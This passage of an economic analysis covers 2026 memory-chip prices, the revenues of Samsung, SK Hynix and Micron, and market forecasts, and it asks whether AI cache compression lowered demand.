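TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) attributes the slowdown in price rises after June to two causes: makers of PCs and phones were reaching the limit of what they could afford, and prices were already so high that further large percentage rises were difficult. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) adds that several American cloud companies had signed agreements that limited price increases, and that some suppliers had already built expected rises into their second-quarter prices. More efficient AI was not among the reasons TrendForce gave. Even at the slower rate of 15% a quarter, prices rise by about 75% in a year.

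In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* also raised the forecast for the whole memory market, from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion for 2026 and from $842.7 billion to $1.28 trillion for 2027. One reason it gave was that KV caches were growing along with context lengths, which raised demand for HBM and DRAM. Two months earlier, investors had sold memory shares over a method for shrinking those caches. But the forecasts are in dollars, so they rise when memory becomes more expensive, even if customers buy no more of it.

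### Results at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron

All three large makers earned far more DRAM revenue in the third quarter than in the first. The third-quarter figures come from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which reports TrendForce's data.

| DRAM revenue, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Rise from first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
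| Samsung | 37.3 | 61.0 | 72.8 | 95% |
| SK Hynix | 28.0 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 98% |
| Micron | 21.8 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 83% |
| Whole industry | 97.0 | 154.7 | 192.6 | 99% |

SK hynix's total revenue, including flash, rose from 52.6 trillion won in the first quarter to 79.3 trillion in the second. For the third, SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion, or 80% of revenue. Brokerages had expected revenue of about 98 trillion won and a profit of about 77 trillion, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

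*SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026) reports that the company's one disappointment was in the second quarter, when revenue fell slightly short of forecasts because DRAM sales were weaker than analysts had expected. TrendForce's explanation, which did not involve compression, was that HBM made up a larger share of SK Hynix's shipments than of its rivals', which held back the rise in its average price. In the third quarter, sharp price increases for cloud customers gave SK Hynix the fastest growth of the three.

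In March, most analysts thought HBM was the memory least at risk from TurboQuant. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because other DRAM grew faster, according to Counterpoint Research data reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Counterpoint's Brady Wang attributed that growth to AI agents, which rely heavily on general-purpose servers with ordinary memory.

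Samsung made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter. Micron's DRAM revenue grew by 10.4% in that quarter, the slowest growth of the three, but was still 83% higher than in the first quarter.

### Price and quantity

Counterpoint put worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter at just under $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments in bits rose by only about 4%. TechRadar does not make clear whether the 4% is a yearly or quarterly change, but prices account for most of the revenue increase in either case. If shipments grew by 4% over the year, the average price per bit was 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. If they grew by 20%, roughly the rate Micron had forecast for 2026, it was 3.9 times as high.

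The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. Counterpoint's MS Hwang put earlier prices at 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. Memory modules for servers cost about $1 per gigabit at the peak of the 2018 boom.

Prices rose this much while output barely changed, so buyers must want considerably more memory than factories can make. Demand therefore did not collapse within months, which was the worst fear in March 2026. Memory savings by AI companies may still have reduced demand somewhat, because prices might have risen further without them.

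They also cannot show that efficiency increased the use of memory. In the earlier example, the factories sell 100 units whether compression reduces demand to 120 or sets off a Jevons paradox and raises it to 180. Total use equals factory capacity in both cases, so it doesn't show how compression affected demand. The price rises to 1.44 times its starting level in the first case and 3.24 times in the second, but using it as evidence requires knowing what it would have been without compression.

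It is very hard to estimate what drove memory prices in 2026. Large cloud companies' capital spending was on course to rise 98% over the year, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), and AI agents were adding to demand for ordinary servers. Few operators were using TurboQuant, so even a perfect estimate of what drove prices would reveal little about TurboQuant.

High prices can also lead to more efficient use of memory, because they give operators a strong reason to compress their caches. At $15 per gigabyte, the 43 GB cache for one long conversation on the 70-billion-weight Llama model takes up about $650 worth of memory. At 25 cents per gigabit ($2 per gigabyte), it would have taken up less than $90 worth. HBM4 costs more than average, so the true figure is probably higher. One would therefore expect high prices and more compression to occur together, even if compression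 did nothing to increase demand.

TrendForce's August forecast shows how strong this incentive had become. It expected memory to take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total capital spending would grow by another 50%. Those figures imply that memory spending would more than double while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, fell by about 9%. Cloud companies can't use much more memory without processors and buildings to put it in, so either much of the extra money would pay for higher prices or the companies would look for ways to need less memory.

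### Phones and PCs with less memory

Memory supply also shifted from consumers to data centres, which total shipments don't show. In September 2026, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $48 under contract, up from $8.70 in October 2025. A laptop with 16 GB of memory needs eight of these chips, so its memory went from about $70 to $384. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%, TechRadar reported. The high prices both hurt and helped Samsung, whose mobile and network division made an operating loss in the same quarter that the company as a whole earned a record profit.

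Evertiq reported in October that PC brands were saving memory by fitting smaller drives in mainstream models, while phone makers were using up old stocks of flash and buying only enough to stay on good terms with suppliers. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) reported that industry sources expected leading manufacturers to supply 30–50% less DRAM for the next two or three quarters. TrendForce, by contrast, expected shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if Han's sources meant the supply left for smaller customers after cloud companies had taken theirs.

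Because of this shift, AI's use of memory may have grown much faster than total output. Suppose that a year earlier half of all DRAM went to data centres and half to phones and PCs. If total shipments then grew by 4% and phones and PCs took 20% less, data centres would receive 28% more. The real shares are different, so this figure is only an illustration.

These priced-out customers strengthen Jackson's case. If cloud companies had needed less memory in the summer of 2026, suppliers could have sold the surplus to phone and laptop makers, though probably at a lower price, since those customers had already refused to pay more.

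### Falling shares in October and November

Memory shares fell heavily in the autumn, although the companies were reporting record profits. One cause was growing supply from CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, because new supply has ended earlier shortages. CXMT's DRAM revenue doubled from $7.3 billion in the first quarter to $14.6 billion in the second, which raised its share of the market from 7.6% to 9.5%. If its prices rose as much as TrendForce had forecast for the market, CXMT shipped about a quarter more memory in the second quarter than in the first.

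In October, an announcement by a Chinese memory maker set off a five-day fall in share prices in Seoul. SK Hynix lost 6% on the fifth day (Moadel, 2026, *SK Hynix Sinks 6% as Seoul Selloff Extends to Fifth Session*). Around 14 October, it lost another 5% and Micron lost 3% as investors worried about a denser CXMT chip design for server memory (Moadel, 2026, *SK Hynix Sinks 5% as China's CXMT Aims at Server Memory*). Western Digital and Seagate also fell, although they make hard disks and CXMT makes DRAM. Investors had also sold memory and storage companies together in March.

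Micron's president said the design, known as 4F², had "no practical benefit", according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Micron had studied the idea for 20 years and saw no workable way to keep shrinking it. That experience gives his view some weight, but Micron would also lose sales if CXMT succeeded.

SK Hynix's results interrupted the decline in share prices. On 28 October, its managers said the company had in effect sold all the DRAM and HBM it could make through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation, and its shares rose by almost 11%. But on 20 November, shares in Samsung and SK Hynix fell sharply again after American technology shares fell and investors worried about an AI bubble, according to *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook* (Choi, 2026). By then Samsung's shares had fallen about 33% in three months and SK Hynix's about 34%,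 according to *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026).

Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis told Lee that memory prices could return to their 2024 levels if the large cloud companies cut the AI spending behind the shortage. His warning was about these companies' budgets, not how much memory their models needed.

TrendForce's forecasts also weakened within a few weeks. On 6 November, TrendForce still expected DRAM prices to rise faster in early 2027, TechRadar reported. By 18 November, it expected the increases to shrink from 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 to 0–5% in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, the year's quarterly increases would still raise prices by 8–31%.

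A week later, TrendForce cut its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for flash, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Some cloud companies had begun to reduce their orders for server memory and data-centre drives. TrendForce expected other cloud companies to quickly buy the DRAM this freed up, but it expected a surplus of flash because output was rising as demand weakened. It forecast that flash contract prices would hold steady or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and then decline for a longer period, according to 观点网's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

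The cut was smaller than the headlines suggested. The new total of about $1,572 billion was still 23% higher than TrendForce's May forecast. It included 29% growth in flash revenue in 2027, because prices were expected to start the year far above their 2026 average.

Flash makers' shares fell furthest. Sandisk lost 11.5% on the morning of 25 November, and International Business Times' *Sandisk Stock Sinks Another 11% As AI Memory Rout Deepens* (2026) attributed the fall to weaker expectations for flash prices, worries about AI infrastructure and lower analysts' targets. Two days later Sandisk rose by 10%, and Micron and SK Hynix by 6%. Sandisk was still 48% lower than a month before, according to Moadel's *SanDisk Jumps 10% as Investors Return to Beaten-Down Memory Stocks* (2026).

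### Whether more efficient AI was to blame

Investors had blamed an efficient model for a fall as recently as September, when DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, but the explanations in October and November were different. On 27 November, TrendForce said that DRAM buying had slowed slightly since early in the quarter and gave three reasons, according to 第一财经. Changes in American policy might delay data centres, Nvidia might alter the financing it offers to smaller cloud companies, and international tensions were affecting the flow of advanced chips and the rental of computing power. TrendForce did not list cache compression or more efficient models. Moadel also cites weaker demand from Chinese cloud companies and growing factory capacity.

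Karl Ackerman of the bank BNP Paribas, who downgraded Micron on 24 November, came closest to making an efficiency argument. Ackerman expected the supply of DRAM and flash to come close to demand by mid-2027, and pointed to upcoming hardware that uses less HBM. This looks like the same change that SK Hynix had described in October as proof of scarcity. The two readings are compatible, since customers may have chosen thinner stacks because HBM was scarce and may keep using them when it is plentiful. But using less HBM in a processor is a hardware change, and nothing in these accounts connects it with smaller caches.

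TrendForce did not mention compression, but that is only weak evidence that compression played no part. The firm tracks orders and prices, and cloud companies do not have to explain why they need fewer chips. Some cloud companies cut back on server memory and data-centre drives, which hold caches when HBM is full. Bloomberg Intelligence had warned in March that flash was more exposed to TurboQuant than HBM was, and flash was the first market to weaken.

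The timing makes compression an unlikely main cause. On 2 October, TrendForce expected price rises to speed up only for data-centre drives, and estimated that demand for them would grow by more than 80% for the year. Less than eight weeks later, it reported that some customers were cutting orders. Operators test and adopt new cache formats gradually, and most had little reason to switch to TurboQuant from the eight-bit caches they could already use. A change in financing or government policy can stop a data centre and its orders within weeks.

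### The market in early December

DRAM was still scarce at the start of December, and the disagreement was about when the shortage would end. On 1 December, Evertiq reported that TrendForce continued to expect conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, and DRAM prices including HBM to rise by 15–20%. Long-term agreements capped the price of nearly half of all purchases.

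| Who | Expectation |
|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | DRAM and flash supply close to demand by mid-2027 |
| Counterpoint | DRAM prices stable from about mid-2027 |
| TrendForce, main forecast | DRAM prices level in the second half of 2027, falling in 2028 |
| TrendForce, pessimistic forecast | DRAM prices possibly falling from the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| GF Securities | DRAM module prices halving in 2028 |
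| Micron | Tight supply through 2028 |
| SK Hynix | Shortage until 2030 |

Micron and SK Hynix expected the longest shortage. They have an interest in saying so, but they also know what their customers have signed. Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, said customers had committed to more than 75% of its 2027 shipments, and SK Hynix's agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Goldman Sachs was between the two camps. It sharply cut its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix but predicted that 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to an article listed by 第一财经.

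Even analysts who expected memory prices to fall did not expect memory to become cheap soon. Jeff Pu of GF Securities thought module prices would most likely fall from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. The 2028 price would still be more than three times the $1.60 to $2.40 implied by Hwang's figures for earlier DRAM prices.

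The long-term agreements would delay any effect of compression on sales. A cloud company that shrinks its caches in 2027 must still take the memory it has agreed to buy, so it would first reduce its other orders. It is uncertain whether customers would keep to the agreements in a deep slump, since customers cancelled many orders in the last one.

If TrendForce's forecast is right, Jackson's argument will apply less to flash makers than to DRAM makers. Suppose flash factories can make 100 units and buyers want only 95. No one is waiting to buy the units that others no longer need, so a 10% cut in buyers' needs reduces sales to 85.5 units unless lower prices attract new customers. Cache compression could therefore reduce flash sales more in 2027 than it could have in March 2026, even if the technology doesn't improve.
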